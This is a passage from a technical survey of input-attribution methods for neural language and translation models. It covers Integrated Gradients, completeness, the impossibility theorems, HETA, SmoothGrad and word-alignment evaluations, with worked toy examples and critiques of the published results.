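(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. At each point, the derivative times the speed of movement gives the rate at which that entry is changing f. Adding these rates over all entries and integrating along the line gives the total change, so

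Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. Unlike the Taylor argument, it keeps the baseline output and does not require the remainder to be small. In practice, an average over a finite number of points approximates the integral. With 50 points, a translation of 20 tokens takes 1,000 backward passes, compared with 20 for ordinary gradients.

Integrated Gradients deals well with saturation, where the gradient is near zero although the input matters. Cui and Fan repeat an example from the original paper:

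F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so F rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input assigns the feature a score of 0 even though it raised F from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from x = 0 to x = 2, where it is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the input of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The shrinking gradients of a confident translation model are a smooth form of this saturation.

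For the toy models, Integrated Gradients from zero also gives the correct total. Along the line, s = p = α. The derivative with respect to s is 1 − α when either feature suffices and α when both are needed, and both average 0.5. By symmetry, p also gets 0.5. The scores are therefore identical for two models that respond in opposite ways to the removal of s. They are also the same for f = (s + p)/2, in which the features do not interact. The even split hides the interaction, which can be detected from the plain gradients because they add up to 0 when either feature suffices and 2 when both are needed.

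Completeness does not determine how the total is split between the features, because every smooth path between the same endpoints gives scores with the same total. Consider a path that raises p from 0 to 1 and then raises s. In the either-suffices model, all the change in f happens while p is rising, so p gets 1 and s gets 0. In the both-needed model, f changes only while s is rising, so s gets 1 and p gets 0. The straight line treats the features alike, which is a reasonable convention but not a property of the model.

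The path matters in real language models too. Nguyen notes that a straight line between embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any token, and the model may behave oddly there. Nguyen cites two methods that change the path and therefore the scores: Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients (2021) and Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients (2023).

Attribution scores depend on the baseline. If an analyst scores only the source and leaves the prefix at its real embeddings, the toy models in effect start from s = 0 and p = 1. The source feature then gets 0 when either feature suffices and 1 when both are needed. These scores add up to what the source contributes given the prefix, as Nguyen explains for the similar case of a prompt and a generated answer. They would distinguish the two toy models, but the prefix gets no score. Running the method from both baselines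 would reveal the redundancy in the model where either feature suffices, because s gets 0.5 when both features start at zero and 0 when p is already present.

Cui and Fan argue that an all-zero input is the natural baseline because people and models both represent an image by its pixel values, which start at 0. They add that it would be extremely difficult to find an input whose output is zero. The case for zeros is weaker with word embeddings because the zero vector, unlike a black pixel, is normally not a real input value, and its distance from the embeddings of real words depends on training.

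### How well completeness holds in a real model

The completeness theorem applies to sufficiently smooth functions, and some networks are not smooth enough. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the line from the baseline to the input and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to every feature, no matter how many points it samples, even though the output changed by 1.

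Similarly, the residual stayed large in Nguyen's completeness test on OLMoE-1B-7B, even with many points on the line. Nguyen computed it by taking the absolute gap between the scores' sum and the actual change for each token of an answer, adding up these gaps, and dividing by the total absolute change.

Nguyen traced the problem to the routing between experts by holding the choice of experts fixed. The model used the experts selected for the real input at every point on the line, although the weights for combining them could still vary.

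| Points on the line | Median residual, normal routing | Median residual, frozen routing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing lowered the residual on all 60 questions with 50 points and on 57 with 200 points. A coding error is an unlikely explanation, since the same implementation matched the exact scores for a linear model to within one part in 100,000. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, gave qualitatively similar results.

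With frozen routing, however, the scores explain a model that always uses the experts chosen for the real input, and the actual model would respond differently to the baseline. Freezing also left a sixth of the change unexplained.

Nguyen ran a comparison on Steerling-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked positions and replays a fixed filling order during attribution. The residual generally fell as the number of points grew. For the base version, it fell from 26 per cent with 128 points to 18 per cent with 256. For the instruction-tuned version, it was still 13 per cent with 2,048 points. Steerling-8B differs from the model with expert routing in many other ways, so the comparison supports the routing explanation but does not isolate routing as the cause. A translation model without experts avoids the routing problem, but the Steerling-8B figures suggest that an analyst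 should still measure the residual before treating the scores as shares of a total.

A large residual did not make the rankings worthless. They beat random order for 91 per cent of output tokens in the deletion test and for 78 per cent in the reverse test, insertion, which restores the highest-ranked tokens first. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with the advantage over random order, at −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Beating random order is a weak test, but these correlations suggest that completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful.

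### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even a complete attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the method is also linear and the model comes from a moderately rich class. Neural networks easily satisfy the condition on the model class. A method is linear if, when a model is the sum of several simpler ones, its scores for that model are the sums of its scores for the simpler ones. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, as is SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

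A single feature is enough to show why. Consider three functions that all go from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1:

- f(s) = s rises steadily.
- f(s) = min(2s, 1) rises to 1 at the halfway point and stays there.
- f(s) = min(3s, 2 − s) rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1.

With only one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the total change, so it is 1 for all three functions. But if each function continues its current trend, raising s slightly above 1 raises the output of the steady function, does not change the one that levels off, and lowers the one that falls back. The score can't distinguish these cases, but the gradients at s = 1 can, because they are 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, while methods that are both complete and linear are not.

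The theorems establish that a rich class of models contains cases in which Integrated Gradients scores fail. They do not establish that a particular trained translation model is one of those cases, so Nguyen's results with deletion do not contradict them. However, a user who has only the theorems and a set of scores has no grounds for assuming that the scores work for the model in question.

Two replies argue that the impossibility theorems do not cover certain methods. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients is not complete on OLMoE-1B-7B and so falls outside the theorems there. That is true, but failing to meet a theorem's conditions does not make a method reliable. Arora and colleagues make a stronger case for their own method, which learns an ordering of a model's components by directly minimising a user-chosen loss. They argue that the theorems do not apply to it, mainly because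 it optimises the task itself, and partly because shifting all its scores by a constant leaves the ordering unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the end task concretely, and they find that repeatedly evaluating the model on changed inputs can then outperform many more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a translation would have used a different pronoun without the word "leraar" in the prefix, the direct approach is to change "leraar" and run the model again.

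### Adding second-order terms

Since the cross second derivative distinguishes the toy models, another option is to compute second derivatives. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, do this for decoder-only language models. They give each input token i the score

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

where β and γ are weights, both 0.5 in the main experiments. The three quantities are:

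- Mᵢ traces attention from the token to the position of the prediction through all layers, taking account of the size of the vectors passed along. These values add up to one across tokens.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- Iᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the token, so it comes from actually masking the token.

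For 512 tokens with 512-dimensional embeddings, the full Hessian would have about 69 billion entries, far too many to store. Pramanik and colleagues instead estimate each token's curvature from the products of the Hessian with random vectors, which they can compute without writing out the matrix.

Their theoretical case rests partly on the remainder formula. They prove that when an analyst predicts the effect of restoring masked tokens from the gradient at the masked input, the error is exactly

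½ |ΔxᵀHΔx|

where Δx is the change in the embeddings and H is the Hessian at some point along the way. This is the same kind of term that the Taylor argument left out. They also claim that the error must be at least ½μ‖Δx‖², where μ is the smallest absolute eigenvalue of H. The both-needed toy model is a counterexample. The eigenvalues of its Hessian are 1 and −1, so restoring s while p is present should produce an error of at least 0.5. But f is a straight line in s, and the error is 0. Positive and negative curvature can cancel, so large curvature does not guarantee a large error.

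Pramanik and colleagues also motivate the method with flat regions, where gradients vanish. One of their examples is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), whose gradient at (0, 0) is zero although moving to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1. Second derivatives do not solve this problem, because they are also zero throughout the flat region. They barely help with the smooth version, log(1 + exp(z)), whose first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005 at z = −10. Second derivatives help when a zero gradient results from an interaction, as in the either-suffices model, but not when the function is flat.

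HETA's curvature estimate may miss even the interaction. The formula for Sᵢ uses only the Hessian block for each token's own embedding, so it omits the cross terms between tokens. In the either-suffices model, each feature's own second derivative is zero, even after taking the logarithm. Masking one feature also changes nothing, because the other is still present. Sᵢ and Iᵢ are therefore both zero, so HETA gives both features a score of zero, as gradient × input does. An appendix instead defines Sᵢ as a sum over whole rows of the Hessian, which includes the cross terms and would give each feature a positive score.

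HETA's reported results are nonetheless much better than those of earlier methods. One test used texts in which distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA reached 10.3 on a measure of how strongly the output distribution responds to perturbing the input according to the attribution scores. The best of the nine other methods reached 2.05, and Integrated Gradients reached 1.87.

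Curvature alone accounts for little of this advantage. Pramanik and colleagues averaged the same measure over three datasets and compared the full score with its parts:

| Version of HETA | Average result on GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Full score | 9.78 |
| Curvature and masking, without attention paths | 4.31 |
| Attention paths only | 3.12 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 |
| Masking only | 2.23 |

A separate test on Phi-3 compared the highest-scoring tokens with annotated ones, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Curvature alone scored 0.68, masking alone 0.82, and the full method 0.89. Curvature alone also varied most when small amounts of noise were added to the embeddings.

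Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The full score averages 9.78, well above the 7.77 average in the main results for the same model and three datasets, though the samples may differ. Another measure scales the attribution scores to add up to one, then subtracts the share on an irrelevant passage from the share on relevant tokens. It should never exceed 1, but the paper reports 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labeled the relevant tokens, so the results show agreement with those models, although some of the paper's descriptions suggest agreement with human annotators.

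Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient-based or perturbation-based methods. The full version took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows and approximating the Hessian reduced this to 580 seconds, with some loss of quality. Even 1,230 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per token on a single graphics processor, seems short for a method described as needing a masked run and at least one Hessian product per token.

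All four models in these experiments are decoder-only. In an encoder-decoder model, the part of the score that traces attention would also have to follow source tokens through the encoder and cross-attention. The attention weights there have the weaknesses that led Ding and colleagues to use gradients.

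## What averaging over noise adds

SmoothGrad also uses information from beyond the actual input, but it needs no second derivatives. It averages ordinary gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) for image classifiers, whose gradient maps often look speckled. They suspected that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply with insignificant changes to the input. To illustrate this, they gradually added noise to an image, but too little for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. They concede that the speckle might still accurately reflect how the network decides.

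Ding and colleagues used SmoothGrad in translation to counter non-linearity and saturation, two problems with a single gradient. Averaging over noise helps with these problems only in some cases.

### The algorithm

To score the inputs to one prediction, the analyst fixes the output word and takes these steps:

1. Draw a noise vector ε with one entry for every number in the input embeddings. Each entry comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
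2. Add ε to the embeddings, run the model, and back-propagate from the output word's score.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients, then average them:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

The analyst then reduces the averaged vector to one score per token, as with an ordinary gradient. Ding and colleagues add the noise to the embeddings rather than to the one-hot vectors that select them. Noise on a one-hot vector would mix a little of every word in the vocabulary into the embedding.

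### The gradient of a blurred model

Let E stand for the average over all possible noise, and define a blurred version of the model:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

For a function without jumps, differentiating the average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

With enough samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of the blurred model. It is still a linear approximation, but of a smoother function.

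The condition about jumps matters for models that switch abruptly between experts. Like Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad misses the effect of a jump, even though a blurred jump has a slope.

For a smooth f and moderate noise, the blurred gradient has the expansion

∇f_σ = ∇f + (σ²/2) ∇(Δf) + (σ⁴/8) ∇(Δ²f) + …

where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each entry of the input, and Δ²f is the Laplacian of Δf. Odd powers of σ drop out because positive and negative noise are equally likely.

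Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, derive a series of this kind. They conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, because the series has no separate smoothing term. But the higher-order terms are themselves the smoothing. For a wave, f(x) = sin(kx), every application of the Laplacian multiplies the function by −k², so the series becomes

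k cos(kx) · (1 − σ²k²/2 + σ⁴k⁴/8 − …) = k cos(kx) · exp(−σ²k²/2)

Averaging over noise with σ = 0.3 reduces the gradient of a slow wave (k = 1) to 96 per cent of its original size and that of a fast wave (k = 10) to 1 per cent.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the same effect in terms of signal processing. Differentiation amplifies fast fluctuations by the factor k, while averaging over noise suppresses them. Together, they favour intermediate frequencies, with a peak at k = 1/σ for waves of equal height. The choice of σ therefore determines which features of the model dominate the explanation.

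The third and higher derivatives of a quadratic model are zero, so every correction in the series is zero and SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient, apart from sampling error. The toy model in which either feature suffices is quadratic. With noise, its derivative with respect to s becomes −ε_p, where ε_p is the noise on p. This averages to zero, so both features still get a score of 0.

With gradient × input, the analyst also has to choose whether to multiply by the original embedding or the noisy one. For a quadratic model, averaging the gradients and then multiplying by the original embedding gives the same scores as using no noise. Multiplying each noisy gradient by its noisy embedding before averaging adds to each token's score σ² times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each entry of that token's embedding. For f = s² at s = 1 and σ = 0.5, the score is 2 with the original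 value and 2.5 with the noisy ones. In the either-suffices model, each feature's own second derivative is zero, so the scores stay at 0 either way.

Saturation is a better case for SmoothGrad. In the earlier example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the function slopes only below x = 1. With σ = 0.5, about 2 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, so multiplying the average gradient by the input gives a score of 0.05. With σ = 1, 16 per cent fall below 1 and the score is 0.32, still short of the correct total of 1. SmoothGrad gives the feature a nonzero score if the noise reaches the sloping region, but the size of the score depends on σ, and the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the correct total.

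### Averaging vectors and averaging norms

If the gradient for one number is +3 in one noisy run and −3 in another, the absolute value of the average is 0. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 3. Similarly, opposite gradient vectors cancel when averaged, but their norms do not. A dot product with a fixed embedding gives the same result whether it is taken before or after averaging.

The description of SmoothGrad by Ding and colleagues has them average the saliency scores of the noisy copies. When the score is the mean absolute value that Li and colleagues used, this means averaging magnitudes, and the result is no longer the gradient of a blurred model. For squares, the difference is exact:

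average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

A related method, VarGrad, uses only the variance of the gradient across noisy runs. Seo and colleagues prove that this variance does not depend on the gradient at the actual input. Adding a linear function to f shifts the gradient by the same amount in every run, so the variance does not change. For small noise, the variance for an entry is about σ² times the sum of its squared second derivatives, including mixed derivatives with other entries.

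In the either-suffices model, the variance supplies the whole score. The gradient for s is −ε_p, whose average absolute value is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

Doubling the noise doubles this number, while the feature's influence on the output stays the same. The score does contain some information, because it would be zero if the two features did not interact and the gradient for s stayed at 0. But its size can't be compared with the scores of features that act on their own. Suppose the model has a third feature r:

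f = s + p − sp + 0.05r

The averaged absolute gradient for r is 0.05 at every noise level. For s, it rises from 0.04 at σ = 0.05 to 0.08 at σ = 0.1, which moves s from below r to above it in the ranking.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer averages of squared gradients because signed gradients can interfere destructively, and they report that experiments with removing pixels support this choice. They also argue that noise filters out fast fluctuations from squared gradients. That part does not hold in general. Their formula contains the frequency content of the model and the noise level but not the position of the input, so it would give every input the same explanation. For the wave sin(kx), the average squared gradient is

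(k²/2) · (1 + cos(2kx) · exp(−2σ²k²))

As the noise grows, this approaches k²/2 rather than zero, so averaging squares or norms preserves the strength of the fluctuations that averaging vectors removes. The result measures how steep the model is around the input, regardless of direction. An analyst needs the signed average to tell whether a token supports a word, but may prefer the norms for finding where the model is sensitive.

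Averaging vectors first doesn't fully remove the effect of noise when n is small. In the either-suffices model, the average of 30 gradients typically has an absolute value of about 0.15σ. Any norm of a finite average is biased upward in this way, so a token whose expected gradient is zero still gets a small score.

### SmoothGrad as a local regression

SmoothGrad can also be interpreted without reference to gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares it with LIME, which runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The paper's variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares, without LIME's distance weights or preference for sparse explanations.

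Least squares gives each entry a slope equal to the covariance between its noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. A result known as Stein's lemma relates this covariance to the gradient:

cov(ε, f(x + ε)) = σ² E[∇f(x + ε)]

Dividing by σ² gives SmoothGrad's expected result on the right-hand side. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore return the same numbers. An ordinary gradient gives the slope of the tangent at x, while SmoothGrad gives the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's outputs across the noisy inputs.

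The best linear function can still fit badly. With noise around s = p = 1, the either-suffices model outputs 1 − ε_sε_p. The product ε_sε_p is uncorrelated with ε_s and with ε_p, so the best linear function is flat and explains none of the variation in the output. SmoothGrad's scores of 0 do not show this poor fit, but an analyst who runs the regression can detect it by computing the share of variance explained. A low share would be a reason to distrust the scores.

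However, regression is a poor substitute for gradients when inputs are long. Twenty tokens with 512 numbers each have 10,240 slopes, and least squares needs more than 10,240 runs to determine them, while one backward pass gives all the derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on much smaller problems, with networks that took 2, 11 or 15 features. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 or more noisy copies, and converged faster when the noise was smaller.

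They also prove that SmoothGrad's expected scores cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs. If no gradient is longer than M, the scores for two inputs differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. The constant appears too small. For f(x) = |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size, the averaged gradient has a slope of about 0.8/σ at zero, above the claimed limit of 0.5/σ. The dependence on σ is still right, and more noise does give more stable scores. This stability comes from averaging over a wider region, so it is weak evidence that the scores describe the model at the original input.

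### How much noise and how many samples

For images, Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They found that 10 to 20 per cent gave clear maps that kept the structure of the picture, although the best level varied between images. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise can push pixels outside their valid range, and attributes up to 12.6 per cent of SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range values.

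Word embeddings have no such range, so the analyst needs another yardstick. A natural one is the length of the embedding, but it is easy to misjudge because the length of a noise vector grows with the number of entries. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, give the approximation for standard normal noise, which for standard deviation σ becomes

E[‖ε‖] ≈ σ√d

For an embedding with 512 entries, the noise vector is about 23σ long. If the embedding has length 1, σ = 0.1 makes the noise vector more than twice as long as the embedding. Noise of 10 per cent of the embedding's length requires σ ≈ 0.0044. Over 20 tokens, the combined noise vector is about 101σ long, and nearly all samples lie close to that distance from the input. SmoothGrad therefore hardly ever samples the immediate neighbourhood of the input, although the shift along any one direction is only about σ.

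Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, set the variance of the noise to 0.15 times the L2 norm of the embedding matrix, a value they chose empirically and checked on a small held-out set. The rule is hard to transfer to another model. If all embeddings doubled in length, the variance would double, but the standard deviation would grow by only 41 per cent, so the noise would be weaker relative to the embeddings. The norm of the matrix also tends to grow with the vocabulary, and vocabulary size has nothing to do with how much noise a single word can tolerate.

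A noisy embedding matches no word in the vocabulary and does not resemble a substitute word. Suppose the noise vector is as long as the distance from "Herr" to "Frau". The noisy "Herr" is still closer to "Herr" than to "Frau" unless the noise moves it at least half that distance toward "Frau". In 512 dimensions, that would be more than 11 standard deviations from the mean. Averaging over noise therefore tests the model at points between and around the words, where the training data provided no examples, rather than with other words substituted into the sentence.

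The random error in the average falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of noisy copies of the input, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. With 30 copies, the error is about 18 per cent of the standard deviation of a single gradient, and with 50 it is 14 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues prove a matching bound, in which the required n grows with the square of the largest gradient and the inverse square of the permitted error, but only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change in their maps beyond 50 samples, and Ding and Koehn used 30.

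Each sample needs its own backward pass for each output token, so a 20-token translation takes 600 passes with 30 noisy copies, up from 20 without them. Smilkov and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to other methods, including Integrated Gradients, by averaging those methods' maps over noisy images. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients on language models. With 50 points on each line and 30 noisy copies, the same translation would take 30,000 passes.

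More samples reduce only the random error. The average approaches the gradient of the blurred model, which may differ greatly from the actual model if σ is too large. The noisy runs already produce output probabilities, so an analyst can check with almost no extra computation whether the model still predicts the same word. If the prediction usually changes, most of the averaged gradients come from inputs on which the model behaves differently than it does on the original.

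### Results on language models

Ding and Koehn compared ordinary gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three language models: an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster recurrent design) and a Transformer. They computed all scores as gradient × input because norms had done much worse in preliminary tests. One dataset, Winobias, consists of sentence openings such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". Ding and Koehn replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict the gender of the next pronoun, so that scores would not reflect unrelated reasons for choosing a word.

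They ran three tests. They counted an explanation as plausible if the noun matching the predicted gender scored higher than the other noun, which would happen half the time with random scores. For input consistency, they swapped nouns for others of the same gender, such as "grandmother" for "aunt", and correlated the scores before and after. For model consistency, they correlated the scores with those from a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The consistency figures below are for the feminine case.

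| Model and test | Ordinary gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plausible explanations | 40% | 98% | 88% |
| LSTM, input consistency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, model consistency | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| QRNN, plausible explanations | 24% | 79% | 77% |
| QRNN, input consistency | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| QRNN, model consistency | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, plausible explanations | 78% | 99% | 81% |
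| Transformer, input consistency | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, model consistency | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Across all four datasets, SmoothGrad made explanations more plausible in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the Transformer, it also beat Integrated Gradients on every dataset and in both kinds of consistency. For the QRNN, it lowered both kinds of consistency while making most explanations more plausible, so an analyst who saw only the plausibility results would have misjudged its stability.

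Ding and Koehn treat consistency as a proxy for faithfulness, but the proxy is imperfect because a method that gave every position a fixed score regardless of the words would be perfectly consistent under these swaps. SmoothGrad is designed to give stable scores, so part of its advantage on the Transformer may be stability alone. That design also makes the fall in consistency on the QRNN more notable. The fall is compatible with the theoretical guarantee of stability, because a new noun moves the embedding by a finite distance and the guarantee weakens as gradients grow.

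*GrAInS* (2025), which uses token attributions to steer language models and vision-language models, is less favourable to SmoothGrad. It compares SmoothGrad with ordinary gradients and Integrated Gradients, and finds Integrated Gradients the most reliable for both kinds of model. Neither this result nor Ding and Koehn's settles which method suits an encoder-decoder model, because the ranking evidently depends on the architecture and the task.

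Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use noise without gradients. Their method, Noiser, adds noise to one token at a time and searches for the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts across all tokens, applies it to each token in turn, and scores the token by how much the probability of the predicted word falls. Using the same amount for every token makes the scores comparable, and choosing the smallest keeps the prediction from changing.

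The test of Noiser used six decoder-only models that completed factual sentences such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". The measure randomly sets parts of each token's embedding to zero in proportion to the token's attribution score, then takes the logarithm of the result relative to random scores, so 0 is no better than random. Noiser averaged 1.81, against 0.59 for gradient × input and 0.48 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

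Most of the advantage depended on the amount of noise. Standard normal noise with no scaling averaged 1.09. Dividing the noise by its expected length, √d, raised the average to 1.72, close to the full search's 1.81. The scaled noise also did better than the search on both Gemma models. These figures measure changes in probability, not averaged gradients, but they support scaling noise by the length of the whole vector.

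The measure may also favour Noiser, since zeroing parts of an embedding is more like adding noise than removing a word. In another test, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a larger language model only the top-scoring half of the words and asked it to guess the completion. It succeeded for 45 per cent of the sentences when Noiser scored the words, 31 per cent with gradient × input, and 51 per cent with a method that blanks out parts of the input.

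## Tests against human annotation

Bilingual readers can usually tell which source word an output word translates, so Ding and colleagues used such judgements to test saliency scores. For each output token, they picked the source token with the highest score, then checked these picks against links human annotators had drawn between the two sentences.

### The alignment experiment

The tests used three kinds of encoder-decoder model, all with attention from the decoder to the encoder: an LSTM, a Transformer, and a convolutional network, which builds each vector from a window of neighbouring positions. Each direction of translation had its own model. The training data contained 1.9 million sentence pairs for German and English, 1.1 million for English and French, and 0.4 million for Romanian and English. The hand-aligned test sets had 508, 447 and 248 pairs, respectively.

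The main test used forced decoding on the annotated reference translations. The usual measure of disagreement is the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of all marked links, sure or possible, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. Take "Ich habe das Haus gesehen" and its translation "I saw the house". An annotator might mark four sure links (Ich–I, gesehen–saw, das–the, Haus–house) and one possible link (habe–saw). Suppose a method proposes Ich–I, habe–saw, das–the and das–house. Two of these links are in S and three are in P, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 37.5 per cent. Picking "gesehen" for "saw" would lower it to 25 per cent, and picking "Haus" would raise it to 50, so a possible link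 costs half as much as a wrong one. If every output word has exactly one sure link and there are no possible ones, the AER is simply the share of wrong picks.

Ding and colleagues compared attention weights with the mean absolute gradient and gradient × input, each with and without averaging over noise. They used 30 noisy copies with σ = 0.15. Averaging the attention weights over noisy copies served as a control, to show whether noise improves any method. For German to English, the AER in per cent was:

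| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Smoothed attention | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

For comparison, two standard alignment programs, fast-align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0. They learn only from the sentence pairs, without using the translation model.

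On the convolutional model, plain gradient × input beat attention, and with SmoothGrad it slightly outperformed fast-align. The plain version's advantage was less general than the table suggests, since it beat attention in all three directions into English but was 0.4 to 1.4 points worse in the three directions out of English.

On the Transformer, adding SmoothGrad took gradient × input from 24 points worse than attention to 17 points better. The same reversal occurred in all six directions, with AERs of 69 to 78 for the plain scores and 26 to 43 for the smoothed ones. Even an AER of 77.7 is better than chance, since a random pick from a 20-word sentence would be right about one time in twenty. The attention baseline was weak. For the Transformer, it averaged the heads of the last layer, and by 2021 researchers had found better ways to extract alignments from attention.

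Merging the alignments from the two translation directions of each language pair gave the best results. With SmoothGrad, the convolutional models scored 22.3 on German, 8.5 on French and 27.2 on Romanian (lower is better), beating fast-align on all three. GIZA++ did better on German (21.4) and French (5.9) but worse on Romanian (27.9). The networks had no training in word alignment, so they must have learned the correspondences while learning to translate.

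Ding and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of gradient × input to its sign. In one German sentence, the convolutional model's mean absolute gradient gave "nur" ("only") a high score for the output word "should", although the reference translation omits "nur". Gradient × input gave "nur" a large negative score, so it could not be chosen as the match for "should". The model was sensitive to "nur", but the word counted against "should", and annotators link only words that translate each other.

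In averages over the six directions with SmoothGrad, gradient × input beat the mean absolute gradient by 10 points on the convolutional models and 7 on the LSTMs, but the two were nearly equal on the Transformers, at 36.3 and 36.0. Ding and colleagues credit the better alignments to the "superior mathematical soundness" of their formula, but the Transformer results do not support that.

### Why plain gradients failed on the Transformer

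Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is highly non-linear almost everywhere, so a local gradient is nearly always a poor guide to how much a word matters on a larger scale.

Several results fit this account. On German to English, SmoothGrad lowered the AER of gradient × input by 6 points on the convolutional model, 16 on the LSTM and 41 on the Transformer. Smoothing the attention weights raised their AER in 14 of 18 comparisons, so noise alone does not explain the gain. Plain gradient × input still had an AER of 76.7 when the Transformer produced its own translations, so forced decoding does not explain its failure either.

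The effect of the noise level also fits the idea that the gradient fluctuates over short distances, though the evidence is thin. Ding and colleagues plotted the Transformer's scores for one sentence at several noise levels. Without noise, "wir" got a very low score for its translation "we", but with σ = 0.15 it got the highest score. Weaker noise did not move the input far enough to add much information, and stronger noise made the alignment almost random. If the gradient does fluctuate this way, an intermediate noise level should work best, because the noise has to span the fluctuations without destroying the sentence.

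For the whole German–English test set, they reported only how spread out the scores were at each noise level. They measured this by entropy, which is low when an output word's scores concentrate on a few source words. The figures for forced decoding were:

| Model | Attention | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.09 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.89 | 2.59 |
| LSTM | 1.75 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
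| Transformer | 1.73 | 1.91 | 2.63 | 2.76 | 2.85 |

The weakest noise raised the entropy by 0.72 on the Transformer, 0.39 on the LSTM and 0.12 on the convolutional model. This suggests that the Transformer's gradients vary over shorter distances, although the same σ disturbs a model with shorter embeddings more. Entropy does not reliably indicate accuracy. When σ increased from 0.15 to 0.3, entropy rose only from 2.76 to 2.85, but the alignment of the plotted sentence deteriorated badly. The Transformer's attention had low entropy but a high AER, so it was often concentrated on the wrong word. Ding and colleagues did not report the AER at each noise level, which would test the effect of noise on accuracy directly.

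The mean absolute gradient, which uses the same local gradients without any noise, reached an AER of 51.1 on the Transformer, slightly better than attention. This suggests that the local gradient does help to locate the right word, and that the problem comes from multiplying it by the embedding.

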